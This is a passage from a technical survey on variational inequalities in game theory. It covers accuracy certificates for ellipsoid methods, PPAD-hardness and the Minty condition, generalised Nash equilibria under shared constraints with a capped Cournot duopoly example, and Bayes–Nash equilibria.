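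The algorithm finds a_t and b_t by working backwards from the last ellipsoid. With n strategy coordinates, each backward step takes on the order of n² operations, about the same as a forward step. Building a certificate only after steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on keeps the extra computation to a small share of the total.

If X lies in a ball of radius R, and F(x)·(y − x) never exceeds V on X, the residual after k steps is at most

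(32R²V/r²) × exp(−k/(2n(n + 1))),

once k is large enough for the certificate to exist. The user needs neither r nor V to run the method or to stop it. F need not be Lipschitz or even continuous. X does need an interior, so a mixed strategy must be written with one probability fewer than there are actions, as p_i is in matching pennies.

By this bound, each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about 28 steps with two coordinates, 1,900 with 20 and 4.6 million with 1,000. For the extragradient average, each further digit multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by ten in any dimension, as long as L and D stay the same. The ellipsoid method therefore suits problems that need high accuracy and have at most a few tens of variables. Nemirovski and colleagues concede that it has little direct practical use, and defend the work mainly because the method underlies the most general proofs that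 convex problems are solvable in polynomial time.

### Does an accurate algorithm always hold a certificate?

Nemirovski and colleagues consider algorithms that know only that X lies in B, a set of diameter D, and that F is monotone with |F| ≤ M. On every such problem, the algorithm must return a visited point whose Minty gap is at most ε. They prove that its record then has weights that form a certificate with a residual of at most √(MDε), even if the algorithm never computes them.

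Suppose the best certificate for the record has residual δ > 0. By a minimax argument, some point z that the separators have not ruled out satisfies F(x_t)·(x_t − z) ≥ δ at every queried interior point x_t. Since |F| ≤ M, the returned point x̂ is at least δ/M away from z.

In a second problem, F takes the same values at all the queried points, but at z it is a vector of length δ/D pointing towards x̂. These values are consistent with monotonicity, and an extension theorem defines the rest of the operator without exceeding M. The algorithm's queries return the same values as before, so it returns x̂ again. Testing x̂ against z shows that its Minty gap is now at least (δ/D)·(δ/M). The algorithm guarantees a gap of at most ε, so δ² ≤ MDε.

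A certificate with residual ε proves a Minty gap of at most ε, but an algorithm that guarantees a Minty gap of ε is only guaranteed to have a certificate with residual of order √ε. If M = D = 1, guaranteeing a gap of 0.0001 implies a certificate with residual 0.01, and ensuring a residual of 0.0001 would require guaranteeing a gap of 0.00000001. The paper proves a version without this loss for minimising a convex function. For variational inequalities, it leaves open whether the square root is unavoidable or a weakness of the proof. The extragradient and ellipsoid methods avoid the loss because the residuals of their certificates satisfy the same bounds as those proven for their Minty gaps.

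### Certificates for a single point

Recent last-point methods produce a simpler kind of certificate as a by-product. When the second projection of an extragradient step moves the point x − αF(y) back to x⁺, the displacement divided by α is

v = (x − αF(y) − x⁺)/α,

and v lies in the normal cone at x⁺. It therefore satisfies v·(x⁺ − u) ≥ 0 for every u in X, just as a separator does. By the argument given for the tangent residual,

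G(x⁺) ≤ D|F(x⁺) + v|.

This amounts to a certificate that puts all its weight on one point, with v replacing the separators. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan call |F(x⁺) + v| the extragradient residual. It is never smaller than the tangent residual, and computing it takes almost no extra work because the algorithm already has every term or needs it for the next step.

Jiang and Yoon build the test into their anchored method, which carries such a vector v_k from step to step and stops once |F(x_k) + v_k| ≤ ε. The last point then has a gap of at most Dε, so the players' gains total at most Dε in any concave game, even one that is not a convex Nash problem. But near a kink, this test can fail in the same way as G. For the payoff −|x|, |F(x) + v| equals 1 at every interior point except 0, and only a certificate that combines slopes from both sides shows how close the player is to the optimum.

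## How hard is the problem without monotonicity?

Checking a profile is no harder without monotonicity, since the gap bounds the players' gains in every concave game. But finding a profile with a small gap can be much harder, because the algorithms described so far rely on monotonicity for their guarantees.

### Finding a small gap is PPAD-hard

PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to finding another path end in a directed graph when one is already known. The graph is made up of separate paths and cycles and has far too many nodes to list, but a short programme returns the nodes just before and after any given node. Another end must exist, but no one knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD.

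*The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* proves that finding an approximate solution of a variational inequality is PPAD-complete. Hardness follows easily from the known PPAD-hardness of finding Nash equilibria in finite games, since these equilibria are solutions of variational inequalities. To prove membership in PPAD, the paper uses a computational version of Kakutani's theorem, which lets it cover any bounded convex set X for which a routine can separate outside points from X. The result concerns approximate solutions because the only exact solution may have irrational coordinates.

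Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) prove in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* that the problem is PPAD-hard even for affine operators F(z) = Dz + c on a cube. Their proof starts from polymatrix games, which generalize networks of pairwise zero-sum games by allowing any payoffs in the pairwise games. If each player has two actions, a profile is a point of a cube, and each player's slope is an affine function of the other players' probabilities. Without the zero-sum restriction, such a game need not be monotone, and finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

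The problem stays PPAD-hard for linear F even when the allowed error ε is a fixed constant, according to a 2015 result by Aviad Rubinstein cited in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026). If F is the gradient of a single function, as in a game where all players receive the same payoff, hardness is known only when ε is exponentially small in the number of coordinates.

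Two-player zero-sum games also become hard when payoffs need not be concave. Bernasconi and colleagues show that if the players share a constraint, it is PPAD-hard to find even an approximate local equilibrium, where neither player can gain much by a small deviation. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) extends this result to players with separate strategy sets.

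### The Minty condition

Some games that aren't monotone are still tractable because they have a Minty solution, a profile x with F(y)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X. The Minty condition requires that such a profile exists.

The common-interest game where both players receive x_1x_2 is not monotone, but it meets the Minty condition. Its two equilibria are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and only (1, 1) is a Minty solution.

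The game of two people with rival plans for the evening violates the condition. If a and b are their probabilities of insisting, then F = (6b − 5, 6a − 5), and the equilibria are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5/6, 5/6). By Minty's lemma, only these three could be Minty solutions. If either (1, 0) or (0, 1) were one, both would be, by symmetry, and so would their midpoint (1/2, 1/2), because Minty solutions form a convex set. But (1/2, 1/2) isn't an equilibrium. For (5/6, 5/6), the Minty product is 12(a − 5/6)(b − 5/6), which is negative whenever one probability is above 5/6 and the other is below it, so (5/6, 5/6) isn't a Minty solution either.

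*Beyond Monotone Variational Inequalities* places pseudomonotone operators between monotone operators and those that satisfy the Minty condition. F is pseudomonotone if F(y)·(x − y) ≥ 0 implies F(x)·(x − y) ≥ 0. For example, the bell-curve payoff exp(−x²) has an operator that is pseudomonotone but not monotone. If F is continuous and pseudomonotone, every solution of the Stampacchia form is also a Minty solution. The Minty condition requires this of only one solution, so the common-interest game can satisfy it without being pseudomonotone.

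The weak Minty condition is an even weaker requirement, which allows the product F(y)·(y − x) to be negative, but no lower than −ρG(y)², where G(y) is the gap at y and ρ is a positive constant. The gap is small near a solution, so the product can be only slightly negative there.

The extragradient method works without monotonicity if a Minty solution exists. In a step from x with look-ahead point y, αF(y)·(y − u) is at most half the fall in the squared distance to u. This is the inequality behind the method's 1/k bound, and its proof doesn't use monotonicity. If u is a Minty solution, the product is at least zero, so no step takes the players further from u. With α strictly below 1/L, the squared distance to u falls at each step by at least a constant times |x − y|². These falls cannot add up to more than the initial squared distance, so after k steps some |x − y| is at most of order 1/√k,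 and so is the gap at that x. By this bound, each further decimal digit of accuracy takes up to 100 times as many steps. *Beyond Monotone Variational Inequalities* proves convergence under the Minty condition for a family of such methods, including ones that use higher derivatives of the payoffs.

### An ellipsoid method with a look-ahead step

Anagnostides and colleagues give the first algorithm that assumes only the Minty condition and a Lipschitz operator and runs in time polynomial in both the number of coordinates d and the number of digits of accuracy. It is a version of the ellipsoid method, which repeatedly cuts an ellipsoid through its centre and keeps the half that contains the solutions.

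The method needs a convex target, but the set of Stampacchia solutions may not be convex. In the common-interest game, it consists of two isolated points. The set of Minty solutions is convex, but testing membership in it can be very hard. The algorithm therefore searches for Minty solutions but only checks whether each centre has a small gap. If the centre a fails this test, every Minty solution x lies in the half of the ellipsoid where F(a)·(a − x) ≥ 0, by the Minty inequality.

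In the common-interest game, the first ellipsoid can be the circle through the corners of the unit square. At its centre (1/2, 1/2) the gap is 0.5, and the cut keeps the profiles with x_1 + x_2 ≥ 1. The next centres are (2/3, 2/3) and (7/9, 7/9). Each step moves the centre a third of the remaining distance to (1, 1), and the gap shrinks to zero.

In other games the cuts can be less informative. In matching pennies, F(a) is perpendicular to the line from a to the equilibrium, so every cut passes through the equilibrium. The ellipsoid may then become extremely thin around a Minty solution even though no centre has a small gap.

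In monotone games, Nemirovski and colleagues use a thin ellipsoid to find weights under which the average of the visited points is nearly a solution. The Minty condition alone does not guarantee that such an average is nearly a solution. Anagnostides and colleagues give the example F(x, y) = (2 + y)(−y, x) on the square [−1, 1]², whose only Minty solution is (0, 0). With weight 3/4 on the point (0, −1), where F = (1, 0), and 1/4 on (0, 1), where F = (−3, 0), the weighted vectors cancel. F at each point is also perpendicular to that point, so these weights form an accuracy certificate with residual zero. But the weighted average of the points is (0, −1/2), where F = (0.75, 0) and the gap is 0.75.

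They also tested the ordinary ellipsoid method against an adversary who chose the value of F at each centre. The centres alternated between the lines x = 1/8 and x = −1/8, and F pointed upwards on one line and downwards on the other. After 1,293 steps the ellipse's short axis was below 10⁻²¹⁸, yet every centre had a gap of at least 0.519. The values of F were consistent with a Lipschitz constant of 8, and the cuts had not ruled out a Minty solution. Restricting the search to the long axis wouldn't help, because F can be perpendicular to that axis, which leaves no direction in which to cut.

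The remedy resembles the extragradient method. From a centre a that fails the gap test, the algorithm takes a gradient step to a look-ahead point

ã = P(a − F(a)/(2L)),

and uses F(ã) instead of F(a) as the direction of the cut, which still passes through a. Three inequalities show that the Minty solutions now lie strictly on one side:

1. By the projection property, F(a)·(a − ã) ≥ 2L|a − ã|².
2. F is L-Lipschitz, so replacing F(a) with F(ã) lowers the left side by at most L|a − ã|². Hence F(ã)·(a − ã) ≥ L|a − ã|².
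3. For any Minty solution x, F(ã)·(ã − x) ≥ 0.

Adding the last two gives F(ã)·(a − x) ≥ L|a − ã|². The right side can't be very small, because a point that barely moves under a gradient step has a small gap. If |F| ≤ B and X lies in a ball of radius R, a gap above ε implies that the right side is at least

γ = Lε²/(B + 4RL)².

In matching pennies, F(a) = (0, 0.4) at a = (0.6, 0.5). With L = 4, the look-ahead point is ã = (0.6, 0.45), where F(ã) = (0.2, 0.4). For the equilibrium x = (1/2, 1/2), F(a)·(a − x) = 0 but F(ã)·(a − x) = 0.02, so the new cut passes about 0.045 away from the equilibrium.

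Because of this margin, every such cut keeps all points of X within γ/B of any Minty solution. When a centre lies outside X, the algorithm uses a separator, which removes no point of X. So if a Minty solution exists, the ellipsoid always contains every point of X within γ/B of it. This neighbourhood has positive volume because X has an interior. Each cut reduces the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed factor, so the algorithm must find a centre with a gap of at most ε before the ellipsoid's volume falls below that of the neighbourhood.

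Each extra decimal digit of accuracy makes γ a hundred times smaller, which adds about 23d² steps to the paper's bound. That is 92 steps for two coordinates and 9,200 for 20. The algorithm also works under the weak Minty condition if ρ is at most 1/(72R²L).

### Why the algorithm doesn't return a Minty solution

Finding a Minty solution can take far longer than finding a point with a small gap, even when a Minty solution is sure to exist. Suppose a single player chooses a number in [0, 1], and the payoff is flat except for one smooth bump whose width is proportional to ε. The top of the bump is a Minty solution. Every point on the flat part solves the Stampacchia form exactly. The slope there is zero wherever the bump is, so finding the bump takes on the order of 1/ε evaluations. With d coordinates, the bump can be near any of a cube's 2^d corners, and the search may need on the order of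 2^d evaluations.

This payoff isn't concave, so the flat points that the algorithm may return are not equilibria. Anagnostides and colleagues show that a condition weaker than concavity rules out such failures. For one player with best choice x*, it requires that

u(x*) − u(y) ≤ F(y)·(y − x*)/λ for every y,

for some λ between 0 and 1. The best choice is then a Minty solution, and a gap of ε proves that the player is within ε/λ of the best possible payoff.

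### What the algorithm returns when the condition fails

A user can run the algorithm without knowing whether a game satisfies the Minty condition, and the algorithm may find an equilibrium even if the game doesn't satisfy it. In the game about the evening, if the algorithm starts from the circle through the corners, its third centre is (7/9, 7/9). This point has a gap of 0.148 and is close to the mixed equilibrium at (5/6, 5/6).

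If no centre passes the gap test before the volume falls below its limit, there is no Minty solution. The algorithm's record then contains a proof. For every candidate z in X, some look-ahead point ã_t violates the Minty inequality by at least γ/2. Different candidates may require different look-ahead points, but the minimax theorem provides a single set of weights w_t, adding up to 1, such that

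the sum over t of w_t F(ã_t)·(z − ã_t) ≥ γ/2 for every z in X.

The algorithm finds these weights by solving a convex problem of polynomial size. Anyone can verify them with one linear minimisation over z.

The weights define a probability distribution over profiles. A distribution solves an expected variational inequality, a notion due to Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, if the average of F(x)·(z − x) over x drawn from the distribution is at least zero for every z. The solution is strict if this average is above the same positive number for every z. A single profile x can never be a strict solution, because setting z = x gives zero.

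The Minty condition holds exactly when no strict solution exists. If z is a Minty solution, F(x)·(z − x) is at most zero at every x, so its average under any distribution is also at most zero, which rules out a strict solution. The converse follows from the minimax theorem.

In finite games, these distributions are closely related to coarse correlated equilibria. Suppose a mediator draws a profile at random and tells each player what to play. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average by committing in advance to a fixed strategy instead of following the mediator. The expected variational inequality requires only that the players' gains from such commitments add up to at most zero.

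In the evening example, suppose a fair coin decides who insists. Each person then earns 3 on average. Someone who always insisted would earn 2.5, and someone who always accepted would earn 0.5, so each loses at least 0.5 by ignoring the coin. The two losses total at least 1, which makes the coin toss a strict solution. Calculating with the operator gives the same bound. F is (−5, 1) at (1, 0) and (1, −5) at (0, 1), so the average of F(x)·(z − x) is 5 − 2(z_1 + z_2), which is at least 1 on the unit square. Because the coin toss is a strict solution, the game has no Minty solution.

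For players who learn, the same duality means that the Minty condition holds in a finite game exactly when their regrets never add up to less than zero, whatever sequence of profiles they play. If the two people alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), each has an average regret of −0.5, so the condition fails in their game.

For any Lipschitz operator, the algorithm returns in polynomial time either a profile with a gap of at most ε or a strict solution with a margin of order ε². The problem is easy only because the algorithm may return either one. Finding a profile with a small gap is PPAD-complete on its own, and deciding whether a strict solution exists is NP-complete.

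### Deciding whether the Minty condition holds

Deciding whether a game meets the Minty condition is coNP-complete. When the condition fails, a strict solution proves it, and the proof is short because a polynomial number of profiles is always enough. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem is hard even when a small constant error is allowed, both for two-player games with bilinear payoffs and for games with many players who each have two actions.

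The proof uses games in which only one player's payoff varies. A Minty solution then amounts to a dominant strategy, one that is best for that player whatever the others do. Let f be a bilinear function whose highest value is hard to find, and let v be a threshold. The player can take a safe payoff of v or enter a contest that pays f. The opponent chooses some of the inputs to f or refuses to take part, in which case a player who enters the contest loses 2. If f never exceeds v, the safe option is dominant. If f is noticeably above v somewhere, no strategy is dominant, because the safe option sometimes earns less than the contest and the contest sometimes loses 2. Deciding whether the Minty condition holds therefore reveals whether f ever exceeds v.

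The question is easy for finite games whose payoff tables list every outcome. A linear programme can then search all distributions over outcomes for the strictest solution. The tables grow exponentially with the number of players, so this method is practical only when there are few. The hardness result covers games with many players whose payoffs are given by a short formula.

### Harmonic games

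A harmonic game is a finite game with positive weights w_i and mixed strategies x_i that use every action, such that at every profile a

the sum over i of w_i[u_i(a) − u_i(x_i; a)] = 0.

At every profile a, the players' weighted gains and losses from switching alone to their parts of x cancel. So x is a Minty solution of the game in which each payoff u_i is multiplied by w_i, and the Minty inequality holds with equality everywhere. Ozan Candogan and co-authors introduced a narrower version of these games in 2011 and showed that every finite game splits into a potential game, where interests align, and a harmonic game, where they conflict.

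Matching pennies is harmonic, and it remains harmonic if player 1's payoff is multiplied by 10. But the rescaled game has no Minty solution, because the Minty product relative to its only equilibrium, still (1/2, 1/2), is −36(p_1 − 1/2)(p_2 − 1/2), which is negative when both players favour heads. Weights of 1 for player 1 and 10 for player 2 make the product zero again.

In a large game the weights are usually unknown, so Anagnostides and colleagues search over the weights w_i together with the products w_ix_i. The new problem meets the Minty condition, but recovering x_i requires dividing by w_i, which may be exponentially small, so the Lipschitz constant L may be exponentially large. A method whose running time grew in proportion to L could then take exponentially long, but the ellipsoid algorithm's running time grows only with the logarithms of L and 1/ε, so it remains polynomial. This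 gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for approximate equilibria of harmonic games with many players, provided that each player's expected payoffs are easy to compute.

### Two-player concave games

A strict solution of the expected variational inequality guarantees only that the players' gains from ignoring the mediator sum to a negative number, so one player might still gain if another would lose more. For two-player concave games, Anagnostides and colleagues get a stronger result by again treating the players' weights as variables. Their algorithm returns either an ε-equilibrium or a strict coarse correlated equilibrium, in which each player loses by committing to any fixed strategy. The guaranteed loss is only of order ε⁶.

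One of the weights may be arbitrarily close to zero, which causes a new difficulty. If player 2's weight is nearly zero, the algorithm replaces player 2's strategy with a best reply to player 1's. If player 1's strategy is nearly a best reply to player 2's new strategy, the two form an approximate equilibrium. Otherwise, a gradient step for player 1 gives a strict cut, because player 2's part of the product has too little weight to cancel player 1's part.

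The result can't extend to three players unless finding equilibria of two-player games is easy. Adding a third player whose payoff is always zero leaves the first two players' equilibria unchanged, but the third player never loses by deviating, so no coarse correlated equilibrium of the larger game is strict. An algorithm with the same guarantee for three players would therefore always return an approximate equilibrium, and so would solve every two-player concave game.

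## What changes when players share constraints?

The equivalence between equilibria and solutions of the variational inequality assumes that each player chooses from a fixed set of strategies, whatever the others do. Shared resources break this assumption, because the more capacity one player takes, the less remains for the others. Suppose a regulator caps total output in the Cournot duopoly:

q_1 + q_2 ≤ 4.

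If firm 2 produces 3, firm 1 may produce at most 1.

In general, let X_i(x) be the set of strategies open to player i when the others play their strategies in the profile x. The profile is a generalised Nash equilibrium if each x_i belongs to X_i(x) and no player i can gain by switching to another strategy in X_i(x). Facchinei and Kanzow (2007), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, trace the idea to Debreu's 1952 paper. Two years later, Kenneth Arrow and Debreu used it to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium. In their model, the purchases a consumer can afford depend on prices.

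Some economists objected that this isn't a game at all. Tatsuro Ichiishi pointed out in 1983 that players must know the others' strategies before they know their own options. If both firms choose to produce 3 at the same time, they break the cap, and the outcome is undefined. Facchinei and Kanzow reply that the concept is also useful for designing rules. For example, internet lines bundled in one cable interfere with each other, so engineers set their transmission powers using a generalised equilibrium in which each line uses as little power as possible while keeping a guaranteed data rate. A single operator computes this equilibrium, so no one actually plays the game.

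### A whole segment of equilibria

If the rival produces q_j, firm i may produce up to 4 − q_j. Without the cap it would choose (9 − q_j)/2, which always exceeds 4 − q_j. Its profit is concave and so increases up to the limit, and the firm uses all the capacity its rival leaves. The generalised equilibria are therefore exactly the points with q_1 + q_2 = 4, from (0, 4) to (4, 0). The margin is 5 at each of them, so the firms earn 5q_1 and 5q_2, a total of 20.

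A looser cap leaves fewer equilibria. With a cap of 5, the equilibria range from (1, 4) to (4, 1), and with a cap of 6 or more, the only equilibrium is (3, 3).

The capped game has all these equilibria even though its operator is strongly monotone with modulus 1. To see why the uniqueness proof fails, let K(x) be the product of the sets X_i(x). The quasi-variational inequality is to find x in K(x) with

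F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in K(x).

If payoffs are concave and the sets X_i(x) are convex, the solutions of the quasi-variational inequality are exactly the generalised equilibria. The proof for fixed strategy sets carries over because K(x) is an ordinary product set once x is fixed. For example, at x = (1, 3), K(x) contains outputs up to 1 for firm 1 and up to 3 for firm 2. Since F(x) = (−4, −2), we have F(x)·(y − x) = 4(1 − y_1) + 2(3 − y_2), which is never negative on K(x), so (1, 3) is a solution.

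The set of test profiles now changes with the candidate solution. The uniqueness proof tests each of two solutions against the other and adds the resulting inequalities, which fails here because (3, 1) does not belong to K(x) at x = (1, 3). Projection algorithms have a similar problem, because the set they project onto changes at every step. Facchinei and Kanzow consider the theory of quasi-variational inequalities far less advanced than that of ordinary ones. In the worst case, both kinds are equally hard, since *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* proves that finding an approximate solution is PPAD-complete for quasi-variational inequalities too. But monotonicity, which makes ordinary variational inequalities tractable, no longer has the same consequences.

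### Solving on the joint set

A simpler route is available when all the players face the same convex constraint. Suppose there is one closed convex set C of allowed profiles, and player i may choose y_i exactly when the resulting profile belongs to C. Facchinei and Kanzow call such games jointly convex. The capped duopoly is jointly convex, and its C is the triangle of non-negative outputs that add up to at most 4. The internet line example is not jointly convex, at least as described, because each line has its own data-rate requirement.

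In a jointly convex game, one can solve the ordinary variational inequality on C: find x in C with

F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in C.

The solutions are called variational equilibria, and each is a generalised equilibrium. The earlier proof for concave payoffs still works because each of its test profiles changes only one player's strategy, and such a profile belongs to C whenever the change is allowed.

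The converse fails because a joint move in C may combine individual moves that the players could not make alone. At (1, 3), take the test profile (4, 0). Firm 1 expands by 3 while firm 2 contracts by 3, and

F(x)·(y − x) = −4·3 + (−2)·(−3) = −6.

So (1, 3) is not a variational equilibrium, although firm 1 has no room to expand unless firm 2 makes way.

C does not depend on x, so the earlier existence and uniqueness results apply and the capped duopoly has exactly one variational equilibrium. It is (2, 2), where F = (−3, −3) and F(x)·(y − x) = 3(4 − y_1 − y_2), which is never negative on C.

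### One price for everyone

At a generalised equilibrium, each player has a shadow price for the shared constraint, which is the rate at which that player's payoff would rise if the constraint were relaxed for that player alone. When both firms produce, each firm's shadow price is the slope of its profit with respect to its own output. The shadow prices are 4 and 2 at (1, 3), and both are 3 at (2, 2).

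A variational equilibrium has the same price for everyone. If two active firms had different slopes, shifting a little capacity from the firm with the lower slope to the other would stay within C and make F(x)·(y − x) negative, which the variational inequality forbids. For linear constraints, Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017) prove in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* that a common price can replace the constraint. In the duopoly, the regulator could abolish the cap and charge both firms 3 per unit. Each firm would then earn q_i(6 − q_1 − q_2), and the only equilibrium would be (2, 2). To obtain (1, 3) instead, the regulator would have to charge firm 1 a price of 4 and firm 2 a price of 2.

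Rosen's 1965 paper describes these other equilibria with weights. A normalised equilibrium with weights r_i is a variational equilibrium of the game in which each payoff u_i is multiplied by r_i. The weighted prices are then equal, so (1, 3) corresponds to weights of 1 and 2. Equal weights give the variational equilibria of the original game.

The price also makes computation easier. Projecting onto C requires everyone's strategies at once, but with a price, each player can project onto their own set. In one algorithm by Paccagnan and colleagues, players take gradient steps on their payoffs net of the price, while a coordinator raises the price when total use exceeds capacity and lowers it when capacity is left over. The coordinator acts like an extra player with payoff λ(q_1 + q_2 − 4), where λ is the price. Because this payoff is linear in λ, the enlarged game is monotone but not strongly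 monotone, even when the original game is strongly monotone.

In *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad (2026) penalise violations of the shared constraints instead of using Lagrange multipliers. Their centralised method needs only projections onto the players' own sets. For strongly monotone games, its squared distance to the variational equilibrium after t steps is of order 1/t^(2/3) if some profile strictly satisfies every shared constraint. The order improves to 1/t if the constraints are linear and the players' own sets are polyhedra.

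### A cap on one road

Paccagnan and colleagues apply the theory to a road network based on the German city of Oldenburg, with 175 junctions and 213 roads. They simulate 60 drivers with random origins and destinations during a two-hour rush. Each driver wants a short travel time but dislikes leaving a preferred route. The drivers ignore their own small effect on congestion, so the outcome is a Wardrop equilibrium. This equilibrium solves a variational inequality on the same joint set as the Nash equilibrium, but the operator leaves out each driver's own effect on congestion.

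Without a cap, 10 per cent of the drivers use one road and queue there for 7.28 minutes. When the authorities admit at most 3 per cent, the queue falls to 1.42 minutes, but queues on the alternative route grow visibly. The cap therefore shifts some of the congestion to other roads, which may still be worthwhile if the aim is to reduce noise or pollution in one neighbourhood. A suitable toll on that road, the same for every driver, would produce the same equilibrium without a cap.

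### Checking an approximate equilibrium

Under a shared constraint, an ε-equilibrium is an allowed profile from which no player can gain more than ε by an allowed deviation, as Parise and colleagues define it. Suppose a checker computes the gap on the joint set,

the maximum over y in C of F(x)·(x − y).

The gap still bounds how much each player can gain by deviating alone, because the tangent bound applies to one deviation at a time and an allowed deviation keeps the profile in C. A profile in C with a gap of at most ε is therefore an ε-equilibrium.

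The original proof also bounded the sum of the gains, by combining every player's best deviation into one test profile. When players share a constraint, that profile may violate it. At (1, 1), each firm could expand alone to 3 and gain 8, for a total gain of 16. If both expanded, they would produce 6, exceeding the cap. The gap on C is only 12, smaller than the total gain. With n players, the proof now shows only that the total gain is at most n times the gap.

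A true equilibrium can also fail the test. At (1, 3) no firm can gain by deviating alone, yet the gap is 6, attained at the test profile (4, 0). A large gap on C therefore doesn't show that a profile is far from an equilibrium. In a strongly monotone game, the gap bounds the distance to the variational equilibrium, by the same formula as before. At (1, 3) the bound is √6 ≈ 2.45, and the true distance is about 1.41.

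A checker who wants to accept every generalised equilibrium should maximise over K(x) instead. This takes one linear maximisation per player, over the strategies that the other players' choices allow. Since K(x) is a product set, the maximum again bounds the total gain, and it is zero exactly at the generalised equilibria.

| Profile | Largest gain by one firm | Total gain | Gap on K(x) | Gap on C |
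|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 8 | 16 | 24 | 12 |
| (1.9, 1.9) | 0.62 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either way, the checker must first confirm that the profile satisfies the constraint, because the gap can be negative when it doesn't. At (2.01, 2.01), which slightly exceeds the cap, the gap on C is −0.06. An algorithm that enforces the cap only through prices or penalties can stop at such a point.

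### Should the variational equilibrium be the one to select?

The equilibria of the capped duopoly differ in how they divide a fixed profit of 20 between the firms. Kulkarni (2019), in *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria*, argues for the variational one on grounds of anonymity. If an administrator enforces the constraint through prices, any other equilibrium requires charging players different prices, which the administrator can't do without telling them apart. According to *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012), under general conditions a variational equilibrium exists whenever a generalised one does, so this choice is usually available.

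Efficiency is a reason to choose the variational equilibrium in some games. Kulkarni shows that it maximises the total payoff, as a competitive market would, when each player's payoff depends only on their own share of a resource. Other generalised equilibria can have a far lower total payoff. Suppose one unit of capacity is worth 1 to player 1 and 0.01 to player 2. Giving all of it to player 2 is a generalised equilibrium, since no capacity is left for player 1 to take, but it achieves only 1 per cent of the possible total.

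This guarantee no longer holds when one player's use affects another's payoff. In a two-player version of Kulkarni's example, player 1 earns 0.01 per unit of capacity. Player 2 earns 0.02 per unit and also receives 1 for every unit that player 1 uses. The variational equilibrium gives the whole unit to player 2, because 0.02 exceeds 0.01, and the total payoff is 0.02. Giving the unit to player 1 would raise the total to 1.01.

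Efficiency can't determine which generalised equilibrium to choose in the capped duopoly, because the firms' total profit is the same in all of them. Moving capacity from firm 2 to firm 1 gains firm 1 5 per unit and loses firm 2 the same amount. The transfer creates no value even though the shadow prices at (1, 3) are 4 for firm 1 and 2 for firm 2, because each price is calculated with the rival's output fixed.

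The most serious objection to the variational equilibrium is that it depends on the units in which each player's payoff is measured. Multiplying firm 1's payoff by 3 leaves both firms' best responses and the set of generalised equilibria unchanged, but moves the variational equilibrium from (2, 2) to (3.5, 0.5). Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, find the same effect when two electric cars share one unit of charging capacity. Each car receives 0.5 at the variational equilibrium, but after one car's cost is multiplied by 3, that car receives about 0.659 and the other 0.341.

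A uniform price is therefore fair only if a unit of gain means the same for every player. That is plausible for firms that count profits in the same currency, but much less so for drivers who report how urgently they need to charge, since a driver who exaggerates gets more.

Hall and colleagues propose choosing a fairness criterion openly and then finding the generalised equilibrium that scores highest on it. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over a benchmark. With zero profit as the benchmark, it selects (2, 2) in the duopoly whatever units the firms use. Maximising the lowest payoff also selects (2, 2) in the original units, but if a change of units triples firm 1's payoff, it selects (1, 3), because firm 1 now appears better off. At the variational equilibrium, the same change gives firm 1 more capacity rather than less.

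Such a selection is harder to compute. With a single shared constraint, every generalised equilibrium at which each player has a positive multiplier on that constraint is a normalised equilibrium, so one can search over the weights. With several constraints, the whole set generally has no simple description, although Hall and colleagues give a method for quadratic payoffs and linear constraints. Restricting the choice to variational equilibria may still leave many candidates if the game is not strongly monotone. *Hierarchical Variational Inequality Problem for Noncooperative Game-Theoretic Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2025) proposes that the players choose among them through a second game, without a central authority.

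## How are equilibria checked in auctions, where monotonicity fails?

The games so far assume that players know each other's payoffs, but bidders in an auction usually don't know what the item is worth to their rivals. In a Bayesian game, each player has private information, such as a firm's cost or a bidder's value, and knows only how the others' information is distributed. A strategy is a function that assigns an action to everything the player might observe. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their expected payoff by switching to another strategy.

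If payoffs are concave and smooth in each player's own action, the equilibria again solve a variational inequality. Write σ for a profile of such functions and E for the average over everyone's private information. The problem is to find σ with

E[F(σ)·(σ′ − σ)] ≥ 0 for every allowed profile σ′.

A bid function has a separate value for each of infinitely many possible observations, so the problem has infinitely many dimensions.

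### When monotonicity carries over

Ui (2015), in *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*, shows that a game has at most one Bayes–Nash equilibrium if F is strictly monotone in the actions at every state of the world. An equilibrium exists if the action sets are also bounded, if F is strongly monotone with the same modulus at every state, or if payoffs are quadratic.

The uniqueness proof is the usual one, averaged over everyone's private information, and it doesn't depend on what the players observe.

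Suppose each firm in the Cournot duopoly has a unit cost that differs from its average by a private amount c_i. Payoffs are

u_i = q_i(9 − c_i − q_1 − q_2),

and the Jacobian is [[2, 1], [1, 2]] whatever the costs are, so there is exactly one equilibrium. If c_1 and c_2 are normally distributed with mean zero, equal variances and correlation ρ, and outputs are unrestricted, Ui shows that the equilibrium is linear in what each firm observes. Try q_i = a − bc_i. A firm with cost c_i expects its rival's cost to be ρc_i, so its first-order condition is

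2(a − bc_i) + a − bρc_i = 9 − c_i.

Matching terms gives a = 3 and b = 1/(2 + ρ). When costs are independent, a firm whose cost is 0.3 above average cuts output by 0.15. When costs are perfectly correlated, it cuts output by only 0.1, because it expects its rival to cut back too.

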